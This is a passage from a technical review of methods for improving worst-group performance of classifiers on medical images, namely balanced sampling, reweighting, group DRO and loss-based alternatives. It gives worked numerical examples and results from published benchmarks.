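As an invented example, suppose 9,000 X-rays follow the link between chest drains and pneumothorax and 1,000 break it. A network that relies on drains has to memorise the 1,000 exceptions. Suppose also that the signs of the disease itself are too faint to settle the diagnosis in 20% of all X-rays. A network that relies on those signs has to memorise 2,000 images, so relying on drains requires less memorisation. Giving the 1,000 exceptions a higher weight doesn't change either count. Subsampling to 1,000 X-rays of each kind still leaves 1,000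 images to memorise for a network that relies on drains, but only 400 for one that relies on signs of the disease.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, the celebrity photographs, and on Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained with a reweighted loss and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The largest networks, which fitted every training image, misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training image.

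They then subsampled CelebA to 3.4% of its images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network. The two networks' average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

Model size is less of a concern for newer, pretrained networks. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided the class-balancing method suited the dataset. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

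### Keeping the weights effective

Step 2 of the argument needs the parameters to grow without limit. Anything that prevents this lets the weights keep some influence.

Weight decay penalises large parameters directly. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored part of the effect of reweighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, for reasons they could not identify. The weight decay penalty has to be strong, because it achieves very little if the network can still fit the training data almost perfectly. In Zhai and colleagues' analysis for squared loss, the gap between a regularised, reweighted network and plain ERM is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining training loss, so cutting that loss a hundredfold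 shrinks the largest possible gap tenfold.

The other option is to stop early, which is probably why balanced ERM works in most medical studies. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64, measured worst-group AUROC every 200 batches, and stopped after five checks without improvement. Five checks cover 64,000 images, about a quarter of their MIMIC-CXR training data. A model stopped so soon after its best point is probably far from fitting every label. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four passes needed over 100 before its predictions settled under extreme weights.

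Developers can check this by recording training loss separately for each group. If the loss is near zero for every group, the weights no longer have much effect, and an earlier checkpoint may serve the small groups better.

The weight $n/(K n_g)$ also may not be the best choice. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studied retraining only a network's last layer, where the number of images is often similar to the number of parameters. Weighting still helped there, but the best weights depended on the ratio of parameters to images as well as on class sizes.

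### The evidence that balancing is enough

The claim that simple balancing can match more elaborate methods comes mainly from Idrissi and colleagues. They used four non-medical datasets, two of images (CelebA and Waterbirds) and two of text (MultiNLI and CivilComments). The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to spot toxic comments. Groups combined the label with an attribute, such as hair colour with gender.

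Every method was tested with 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset. Each combination was run five times, and the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data was selected. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Resampling by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
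| Subsampling by class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Resampling by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best mean, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group DRO and resampling by group both average 81.3, and subsampling by group averages 82.2. MultiNLI was also the only dataset on which the three methods that use group labels differed significantly. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is mild, so balancing has all the drawbacks of removing it but little benefit, while group DRO can adjust. They did not test this conjecture by varying the strength of the correlation.

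They also removed regularisation by training to the end with the weakest weight decay. As the max-margin argument predicts, resampling by group lost 12 points on average and group DRO lost 10.3, but subsampling lost only 1.5.

Balancing also needs less tuning because it adds no settings to ERM, while group DRO adds a step size that controls how fast the group weights change. Idrissi and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1 for every dataset, which kept the search equally large for both methods but may have hurt group DRO's performance. Subsampling was the fastest, with a median of 5 minutes per pass, compared with 33 for resampling by group and 39 for group DRO, although a pass through subsampled data covers far fewer images.

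Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection, which holds for resampling but less clearly for subsampling. When models were chosen by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, resampling by group lost 17.2 points, group DRO 14.9 and subsampling by group 10.4. When group labels were left out of training but kept for validation, resampling by class was only 2.2 points behind resampling by group. Subsampling by class, however, was 9.2 points behind subsampling by group, nearly as large a loss as from choosing models without group labels.

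Even ERM did well when they selected it this way. Its 79.7% on CelebA is almost twice the 41.1% that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported for ERM in 2019. The networks and settings differ, so selection can't explain the whole difference, but tuning the new method for the worst group and ERM for the average will exaggerate the new method's benefit.

### Why discarding data can help

Surprisingly, throwing away most of the data can reduce worst-group error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on extreme values.

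If two classes are spread along a line, with 9,000 examples in one and 1,000 in the other, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the outermost example of each. If both classes follow a bell curve, the most extreme of 9,000 examples typically lies about 3.8 standard deviations from its class mean, and the most extreme of 1,000 about 3.2. The boundary therefore moves about 0.3 standard deviations towards the smaller class, and new cases from that class are misclassified more often. Cutting the large class to 1,000 puts the boundary back in the middle. If the examples are instead spread evenly over a range with a hard edge, both classes reach almost the same extreme and discarding data brings no benefit.

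When groups are imbalanced within each class, the extremes tilt the boundary instead of shifting it, making it rely more on the spurious feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on a balanced subsample and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.63 to 0.88 on Waterbirds and from 0.36 to 0.83 on CelebA. Overall accuracy on CelebA fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The networks' main features had long tails, as the theory requires.

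These results show that balancing helps, but they don't show that extreme values are the reason. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last layers approach the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and that the smallest margin did not track group accuracy well. The improvement from retraining was explained by how evenly the groups were represented in the retraining data. The max-margin argument is probably best read as a warning about very long training.

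### Balancing that collapses late in training

LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes in three ways and trained without early stopping until the networks had almost fitted the data, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. With resampling and with reweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments rose and then collapsed, ending no better than without balancing.

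The likely cause is repetition. CelebA has only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training photographs. When resampling draws blond and non-blond photographs equally often, each photograph of a blond man appears more than three times per pass, so the network has many chances to memorise it over a long run. If all four groups had equal weight, each would appear about 29 times per pass. LaBonte and colleagues report that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which is a reason to save checkpoints often and measure worst-group performance at each.

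Subsampling did not collapse in this way, but subsampling by class made results worse for the worst group on Waterbirds. This happened because the larger class, landbirds, included a small group photographed on water, and cutting the class by a factor of 3.3 cut that group too. Something similar could happen with pneumothorax. Patients without the condition are the larger class, and subsampling by class would discard most of the few who have a chest drain, which are the cases that teach a network not to rely on drains.

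A compromise is to subsample partway and then resample. In the running example, a developer could cut the group of 9,000 to 3,000 and then draw equally from both groups. Each image in the small group would then appear three times as often as one in the large group, instead of nine times. LaBonte and colleagues tried this to balance classes rather than groups. It beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and on CelebA it did better than resampling but worse than subsampling.

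Resampling with early stopping is a little like subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that the network may train on every image in the small groups but not on many in the large ones. They calculate that their best CelebA model trained on 44% of the images in the large groups in three passes. Their formula gives 44% after one pass and about 83% after three, so the resemblance to subsampling fades faster than they suggest.

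### When balance makes little difference

Balancing by attribute assumes that a model performs better on a group when that group makes up more of its training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this on datasets including two medical ones, MIMIC-CXR and HAM10000. They took a network trained on a random sample and fine-tuned it on sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%.

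In MIMIC-CXR, where the task was to detect pleural effusion, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning set contained only older patients or none. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial training data, and they didn't benefit from a larger share either. But in HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when fine-tuning had included none of them. Neither a group's size nor its initial performance reliably predicted whether it would benefit.

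Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit of balancing depends on how far apart the groups lie in the network's internal features. If two groups' features nearly coincide within each diagnosis, what the network learns from one group carries over to the other. They prove a version of this for training the last layer only, and across their datasets the separation correlated with the benefit. A developer could measure the separation before deciding whether to balance. They started with a network already trained on every group, so the results apply more to adjusting an existing model than to training one from scratch.

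Balanced sampling often has small effects in chest X-rays. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), it raised the median AUROC of the worst age group across 15 findings from 0.731 to 0.737.

### When positive cases are scarce

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it is fast and needs little regularisation. For medical images, whether this advice holds depends on the size of the smallest group.

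Fractures in MIMIC-CXR are hard to balance because Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 435 fracture-positive X-rays of Black patients among 376,206 images. Subsampling by race alone, with three groups, would keep about 47% of the data. Subsampling by both race and fracture would cut each of the six groups to about 435 images, leaving about 2,600 in total, or 0.7%, and discarding nearly four fifths of the fractures.

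*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to build a subset of the NIH collection with 50 images of each disease in each of four groups defined by age and sex. Although the collection had 108,948 images, only five of the 14 diseases had enough in every group, and a sixth fell slightly short in one group.

Performance on CelebA holds up after such cuts, but recognising blond hair is easy compared with finding a hairline fracture. Idrissi and colleagues wonder whether their benchmarks are too easy. There is little direct medical evidence. *MultiFair* (2025), a fairness method for medical classification, did only slightly worse on downsampled data than on upsampled data, but that doesn't show how plain ERM would do with a few hundred positive cases.

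Resampling keeps every image but repeats the rare ones many times. With six equal groups, each of the 435 X-rays would appear about 144 times per pass. Partial subsampling looks more promising. If a developer limits every group to ten times the size of the smallest, about 19,000 images remain, including 97% of the fractures, and no image appears more than ten times as often as any other. LaBonte and colleagues tested partial subsampling only on photographs and text, so for X-rays it is worth running alongside ordinary resampling with early stopping, which is the safer default when positive cases are this rare.

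## Training with group DRO

Balanced ERM fixes the group weights before training starts, while group DRO adjusts them during training. The usual group DRO algorithm comes from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used it in their chest X-ray comparison. It adds only a few lines of code to ordinary training, but it usually needs strong regularisation. The group with the highest loss is also not always the group that a hospital would call worst-served.

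### The objective and the algorithm

Written out, the group DRO objective is:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

One way to train on this maximum is to switch to whichever group looks worst at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to 1, and solve an equivalent problem:

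$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

For any given model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the inner maximum equals that loss.

Each training step has four lines:

1. Draw a batch and compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group in it.
2. Multiply each group's weight by an exponential of its loss: $q'_g = q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}$.
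3. Divide by the total so that the weights again sum to 1: $q_g = q'_g / \sum_h q'_h$.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g$.

Here $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate and $\eta_q$ is the step size for the group weights. Computing losses and gradients takes up nearly all the training time, so a pass through the data takes about as long as with ERM (the difference was under 5%).

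Suppose a developer sorts X-rays into four groups by whether they show a chest drain and whether they show a pneumothorax, and the network relies on drains to predict pneumothorax. The losses below are invented, and each group starts with a weight of 0.25.

| Group | Loss | Multiplier, $\eta_q = 0.1$ | New weight, $\eta_q = 0.1$ | New weight, $\eta_q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.240 | 0.151 |
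| Pneumothorax, no drain | 1.2 | 1.127 | 0.265 | 0.410 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0.9 | 1.094 | 0.257 | 0.303 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.238 | 0.136 |

With a step size of 0.1, the multipliers add up to 4.252, so the untreated pneumothorax group gets a new weight of 0.25 × 1.127 / (0.25 × 4.252) = 0.265. The network then takes a gradient step in which that group counts slightly more than before, and these small changes accumulate over many updates.

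### Step size

The weights depend on the whole history of the losses. If one group's loss stays 0.3 higher than another's, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of $e^{0.3\eta_q}$ per step. The ratio reaches about 20 after 10 steps when $\eta_q$ is 1, 100 steps when it is 0.1, and 1,000 steps when it is 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues tried these three step sizes, as did Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, who predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. The largest step size is 100 times the smallest, and training behaves very differently across that range. If the step size is too large, one group can take nearly all the weight while the model gets worse on the others, and past losses can keep that weight high for some time after the group has improved. If it is very small, the weights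 hardly change. With a loss gap of 0.03 between two groups and a step size of 0.01, the ratio of their weights is only 1.35 after 1,000 steps.

With equal starting weights and a step size of zero, line 4 minimises the plain mean of the group losses, which is balanced ERM. A search that includes very small step sizes therefore includes a setting close to balanced ERM. If group DRO does much worse than balanced ERM, the cause may be a poor step size.

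The starting weights also matter in short runs. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets each group's starting weight to its share of the data, so training begins as ERM instead of balanced ERM. If those shares are 90% and 10%, and the small group's loss is 0.3 higher, the weights take about 73 steps to become equal with a step size of 0.1.

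### Batches and missing groups

When a batch contains no images from a group, line 2 leaves that group's weight unchanged, as if its loss were zero. The weight then falls when line 3 divides by the total. The group also contributes nothing to the gradient.

This can defeat the purpose of group DRO when a group is rare. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from more than half of ordinary batches of 64. If its loss is 1.0, its weight therefore grows on average as though the loss were 0.47. A common group with a loss of 0.5 would gain weight faster, even though its loss is only half that of the rare group.

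The standard way to keep groups from going missing from batches is to sample every group equally often, as Sagawa and colleagues do. With four groups and batches of 64, the chance that a particular group is missing from a batch is then about one in 100 million. With 64 groups, it rises to 37%. This chance is the same for every group, but when a group does appear, its loss usually comes from only one or two images and is very noisy.

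Fixing the number of images per group in each batch is safer still. *Stochastic Approximation for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that drawing one example from a randomly chosen group at each step gives a weaker guarantee than drawing one from every group. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also draws from every group at every step. The guarantees assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have, but the practical advantage of steadier group losses doesn't depend on convexity.

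Group DRO already weights the groups in line 4, so a developer who also multiplies each image's loss by the inverse of its group's size weights small groups twice.

### Adjusting for group size

Line 2 uses training losses, which underestimate test losses for small groups because a network memorises small groups more easily. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

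They propose adding a term to each group's loss when updating the weights:

$$\ell_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The extra term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it affects training only by changing how much weight each group gets.

With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group, which has 56 photographs, and 0.03 for the largest, which has about 3,500. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the smaller groups did better at the expense of the larger ones. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

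The term would be small for most chest X-ray groups. If $C$ is 2, a group of 10,000 images gets 0.02. The roughly 435 fracture-positive X-rays of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR would get 0.10, which could matter if the group losses are close together. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjustments favouring small groups and adjustments favouring large ones, and neither consistently improved on ERM.

### Why regularisation matters so much

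Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, using pretrained networks. With standard settings, they trained until the networks classified almost every training example correctly. They then tried to prevent such a close fit, either with an L2 penalty (weight decay) 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the default or with early stopping, after one pass through the photographs and three through the text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

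| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO achieved little or nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the multipliers in line 2 are all close to 1 and the largest loss is barely higher than the average. Fixed weights lose their effect for the same reason. Sagawa and colleagues say the standard runs showed no improvement, but their figures for Waterbirds show a 17-point gain, which may be because the weights had some lasting influence before the losses vanished.

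With regularisation, some training errors remain, and the objective again affects which groups they fall in. With a strong L2 penalty on CelebA, ERM classified only 40.4% of its worst group correctly even in training, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Test accuracy followed the same pattern. (On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, so only early stopping was useful.)

Comparing the methods within each row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because regularisation made ERM much worse on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, the best ERM result in the table is 60.0% and the best group DRO result is 86.0%. That 26-point gap is still large, but it's much smaller than the 79-point gap between the two early-stopped models.

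A developer also can't choose between group DRO and balancing from a comparison of group DRO with ERM alone. To compare group DRO with balancing directly, Sagawa and colleagues resampled the groups equally, searched over the same L2 penalties for every method, and selected the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
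| Resampling by group | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Balancing accounts for most of the improvement on the two image datasets. Based on the reported standard deviations, group DRO's remaining lead over balancing is about 2 standard errors on Waterbirds, 1.5 on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. Group DRO also had its group-size adjustment tuned, an option resampling doesn't have. In a later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, which used equally large hyperparameter searches for both methods, only the MultiNLI lead remained large.

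Tuning on Waterbirds is also easier than tuning on hospital data would be, because its validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by worst-group accuracy would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

Group DRO still helped when the groups were imprecise. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the groups were exact and 37.8% for ERM.

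*Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* addresses the need for regularisation by using one objective to set the group weights and another to train the model. It also changes the loss so that the group weights can still trade off performance between groups when the network fits every training label. Early stopping is simpler for most developers.

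### A search for weights

Group DRO is more closely related to reweighting than its objective suggests. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the losses are convex, the group DRO solution also minimises a weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights.

At the group DRO solution, no small change to the parameters can lower the loss of every group tied for the highest loss, since that would lower the maximum. Some weighted average of those groups' gradients is therefore zero. For a convex function, any point where the gradient is zero is a minimum.

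Consider a model with a single parameter $t$ and two groups:

$$L_1(t) = t^2 + 0.5 \qquad L_2(t) = (t-1)^2$$

The first group's loss is lowest at $t = 0$ and the second's at $t = 1$. Balanced ERM minimises the mean of the two losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2t + 2(t-1) = 0$, so $t = 0.5$, where the first group's loss is 0.75 and the second's is 0.25.

Group DRO lowers the larger loss until the two are equal. Solving $t^2 + 0.5 = (t-1)^2$ gives $t = 0.25$, where both losses are 0.5625. This raises the mean loss from 0.5 to 0.5625 but lowers the worst loss from 0.75 to 0.5625.

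Ordinary reweighting with fixed weights can produce the same model. With a weight of $q$ on the first group and $1-q$ on the second, the weighted loss is smallest at $t = 1 - q$, so $q = 0.75$ gives $t = 0.25$. Group DRO finds these weights by itself, while ordinary reweighting requires the developer to know them already.

The equivalence can fail for neural networks, which are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst loss is 0.6, but training with any fixed weights gives a model with a worst loss of 1.0. Such cases may be rare in practice. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that even without convexity, a local minimum of the group DRO objective has zero gradient under some fixed weights, although it might not be a minimum under them. They add that the usual training algorithms fail to find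 the solutions that are not minima, and conclude that group DRO and training on a well-chosen mixture hardly differ in practice.

Sagawa and colleagues point out that the right weights for the mixture depend on the group DRO solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the original problem. Equal weights are a guess, though results on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest they are often a good one.

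A developer can record the group weights $q_g$ during training to see how far they move from equal. If the weights stay nearly equal, group DRO is doing much the same as balanced ERM, which will probably do as well. If one group gets most of the weight, the developer needs to find out why its loss is high before trusting the result.

### Unavoidable loss attracts weight

The first group's loss includes a constant 0.5 that no model can reduce. This constant causes the whole difference between the two solutions. Without it, the losses would be $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2$, and both methods would choose $t = 0.5$.

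Group DRO reduced the first group's avoidable loss from 0.25 to 0.0625. The second group's loss, all of it avoidable, rose from 0.25 to 0.5625. If the first group's unavoidable loss is $c$, between 0 and 1, that group gets a weight of $(1+c)/2$. When $c$ reaches 1, the second group has no influence on the model.

Label noise has this effect with cross-entropy. Suppose every image in a group is perfectly clear but 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The best a model can do is give each recorded label the probability that it is right, which leads to an average loss of

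$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50$$

A group with perfect labels could have a loss of zero on the same images.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested how label noise affects group DRO, using a small linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO ended up training only on that noisy group and had a worst-group test loss of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favours groups whose gradients also help the others. They saw the same pattern with a neural network on handwritten digits. The experiment shows how noise misdirects group DRO's weights, but it doesn't show how balanced ERM would have done, because the comparison is with their own method.

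Poor images can have the same effect as poor labels. Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose images come from a bad camera. Its loss will always be high, so group DRO optimises for that group alone, making small improvements there while doing much worse on everyone else. In a hospital, this could happen with X-rays from an old portable machine, or with patients over 80, whose "No Finding" labels are the least accurate in MIMIC-CXR.

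The regularisation that group DRO needs makes this problem harder to avoid. A network that can memorise wrong labels will eventually have a low training loss even on the noisy group. With a strong penalty or early stopping it can't memorise them, so the noisy group's loss stays high and continues to attract weight. (KL-regularised group DRO limits the damage by penalising weights that move far from a chosen starting point.)

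### Minimax excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the unavoidable part of each group's loss before comparing groups:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left( L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \right), \qquad L_g^* = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

The quantity in brackets is the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does on the group than the best model for that group alone. The method was originally called minimax regret optimisation, but *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) renames it minimax excess risk optimisation because "regret" has another meaning in online learning.

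In the two-group example, the lowest possible losses are 0.5 and 0, so the excess risks are $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2$. Minimizing the larger one gives $t = 0.5$, the same as balanced ERM, but only because the two curves have the same shape. If the second loss were $4(t-1)^2$, balanced ERM would give $t = 0.8$, with excess risks of 0.64 and 0.16. Minimax excess risk would give $t = 2/3$, where both are 0.44.

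Agarwal and Zhang give an example of the benefit of comparing groups by excess error, which is how far a group's error is above the lowest it could be. A single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, must estimate the averages of two groups, and the error is squared. Every value in the first group is 0.1, while half the values in the second are 0 and half are 1. The second group's values vary so much that its error is about the same for either number (0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6). Group DRO still chooses 0.6 to get the slightly lower error, which gives the first group an excess error of 0.21. Choosing 0.3 would give the second group an excess error of only 0.03.

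Agarwal and Zhang's other example favours group DRO. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, so the second is clearly preferable. But if a third model has losses of 0 and 1, the lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, and the first model has a slightly smaller maximum excess than the second. Minimax excess risk therefore selects the first model, even though its loss on the second group is more than twice as high. The first group's very low minimum sets a standard that no model can meet if it also has to serve the second group. They suggest that overfitting could cause this in practice.

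The main drawback is the computation needed to estimate $L_g^*$. Yu and colleagues first find the approximate minimum loss for every group, then run group DRO on the differences between each group's loss and that minimum. With eight groups, a developer would have to train eight extra models before training the final one. Agarwal and Zhang's own algorithm instead solves a full weighted ERM problem every time it updates the weights, which is impractical for a large network.

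Unavoidable loss is hard to estimate for small patient groups. A large network trained on 400 X-rays can memorise them, so the lowest training loss is close to zero even if many labels are wrong, and subtracting it leaves a method almost the same as ordinary group DRO. Measuring the loss on held-out images avoids this, but a network trained on only 400 images will probably do badly on new ones. The group's high loss would then look unavoidable, and the method would give too little weight to a group that mainly needs more data.

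Training a model on each group separately can show the best performance achievable on that group. Słowik and Bottou recommend checking whether this performance is acceptable before using group DRO. If it isn't, they advise looking for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, because changing the groups' weights won't fix the problem.

### Why the worst loss and the worst AUROC can differ

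Group DRO minimises the largest cross-entropy among the patient groups, but medical papers mostly report AUROC. Lowering the largest cross-entropy does not necessarily raise the lowest AUROC, partly because the two can belong to different groups.

Cross-entropy depends heavily on prevalence. A model that predicts a group's prevalence $p$ for every image in the group has an average loss of $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is highest when half the cases are positive. The table gives this loss for the "No Finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, using the prevalences from Zhang and colleagues.

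| Age band | "No Finding" prevalence | Loss when predicting prevalence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 63% | 0.657 |
| 40–60 | 46% | 0.689 |
| 60–80 | 32% | 0.626 |
| Over 80 | 23% | 0.538 |

Patients over 80 have the lowest loss here, even though AUROC is much worse in older patients. A real model also uses the image, so its losses will be lower and the age bands might rank differently. But group DRO with age bands as groups could easily give extra weight to patients aged 40 to 60, whose diagnoses are the most evenly split.

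Rare findings can make the mismatch worse. In the same data, about 1.98% of X-rays from White patients and 0.74% from Black patients are labelled with a fracture. A model that predicted only each group's prevalence would have a loss of 0.097 for White patients and 0.044 for Black patients. Group DRO by race would therefore tend to favour White patients, already the largest group, because more of their X-rays show fractures.

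Pfohl and colleagues observed this problem in hospital records. When they predicted deaths in hospital, the groups' losses mostly followed their death rates and were almost unrelated to their AUROCs. AUROC was 0.73 for both patients aged 18 to 30 and those aged 75 to 90, but their death rates were 0.7% and 4.1%. That difference in prevalence alone would make the older group's loss about four times as high.

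Even within one group, average loss and AUROC can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumothorax a probability of 0.02 and a patient without it 0.01. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1, but the average loss is 1.96 because the first probability is far too low. A model that gives both patients 0.5 has a lower loss, 0.69, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Group DRO can therefore reduce a group's loss by correcting probabilities that are too high or too low, without making the model any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

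Defining groups by both age and diagnosis removes the effect of prevalence, because every patient in a group then has the same label. The loss still doesn't measure how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUROC measures this, but it needs both kinds of case, so a developer has to calculate it for each age band as a whole.

Pfohl and colleagues tried two changes to the weight update. One subtracts the loss due to prevalence, which needs no extra models, unlike minimax excess risk. The other replaces the loss in line 2 with 1 minus the group's AUROC, while the gradient step still uses cross-entropy. Neither generally improved on ERM. With age groups, performance dropped most with the AUROC-based version and least with the prevalence-adjusted version.

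A group may have a low AUROC because it is hard to predict, in which case extra weight won't help much. AUROC is also difficult to estimate during training when positive cases are rare. A balanced batch of 512 patients in six age groups would include about 85 people aged 18 to 30, of whom 0.6 would die on average. More than half of such batches would have no deaths in that group, so its AUROC would be undefined.

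Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, train on AUROC directly by maximising the lowest group-level AUROC, including comparisons between patients in different groups. This brings the objective closer to the usual test measure, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that training only for ranking is unlikely to produce calibrated probabilities. A hospital that wanted to use the model's scores as risk estimates would have to recalibrate them.

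## Methods for missing group labels or a fixed network

Developers can't always get the group labels that balanced ERM and group DRO need. Race may be missing from the imaging records, the scanner model may be recorded for only some scans, and X-rays that show a chest drain may not be labeled as such. Some developers work with a large pretrained network whose parameters they can't change, so they can train only a final layer on top of it.

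If a group label is missing, a developer can sometimes predict it. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* flags an NIH X-ray when the predicted probability of a drain reaches 0.05, and it caught every drain in its test set. But training a detector requires labelled examples, and someone must first suspect that drains matter. Several methods avoid this by using the model's losses to find poorly served patients.

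### Using losses in place of groups

CVaR DRO (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training images. With ten images and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the mean loss of the two worst. The general objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

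A group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can't have a higher average loss than the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest losses. Lowering the average loss on those images therefore lowers the upper limit on the average loss of every such group, including groups nobody has thought of. But those images may have nothing in common, and they can change at every training step.

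Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second, simpler model (the adversary) alongside the classifier. The adversary weights each image based on its features and label, and is trained to increase the weighted loss that the classifier is trained to reduce. A simple adversary can't memorise individual images, so it mostly raises the weights of images that share a recognisable pattern.

GEORGE creates explicit groups by training an ERM network and clustering the images within each diagnosis by the network's internal features. It then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. This works only if the features separate the neglected patients from the rest, and they did not separate the known groups in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' bone X-rays.

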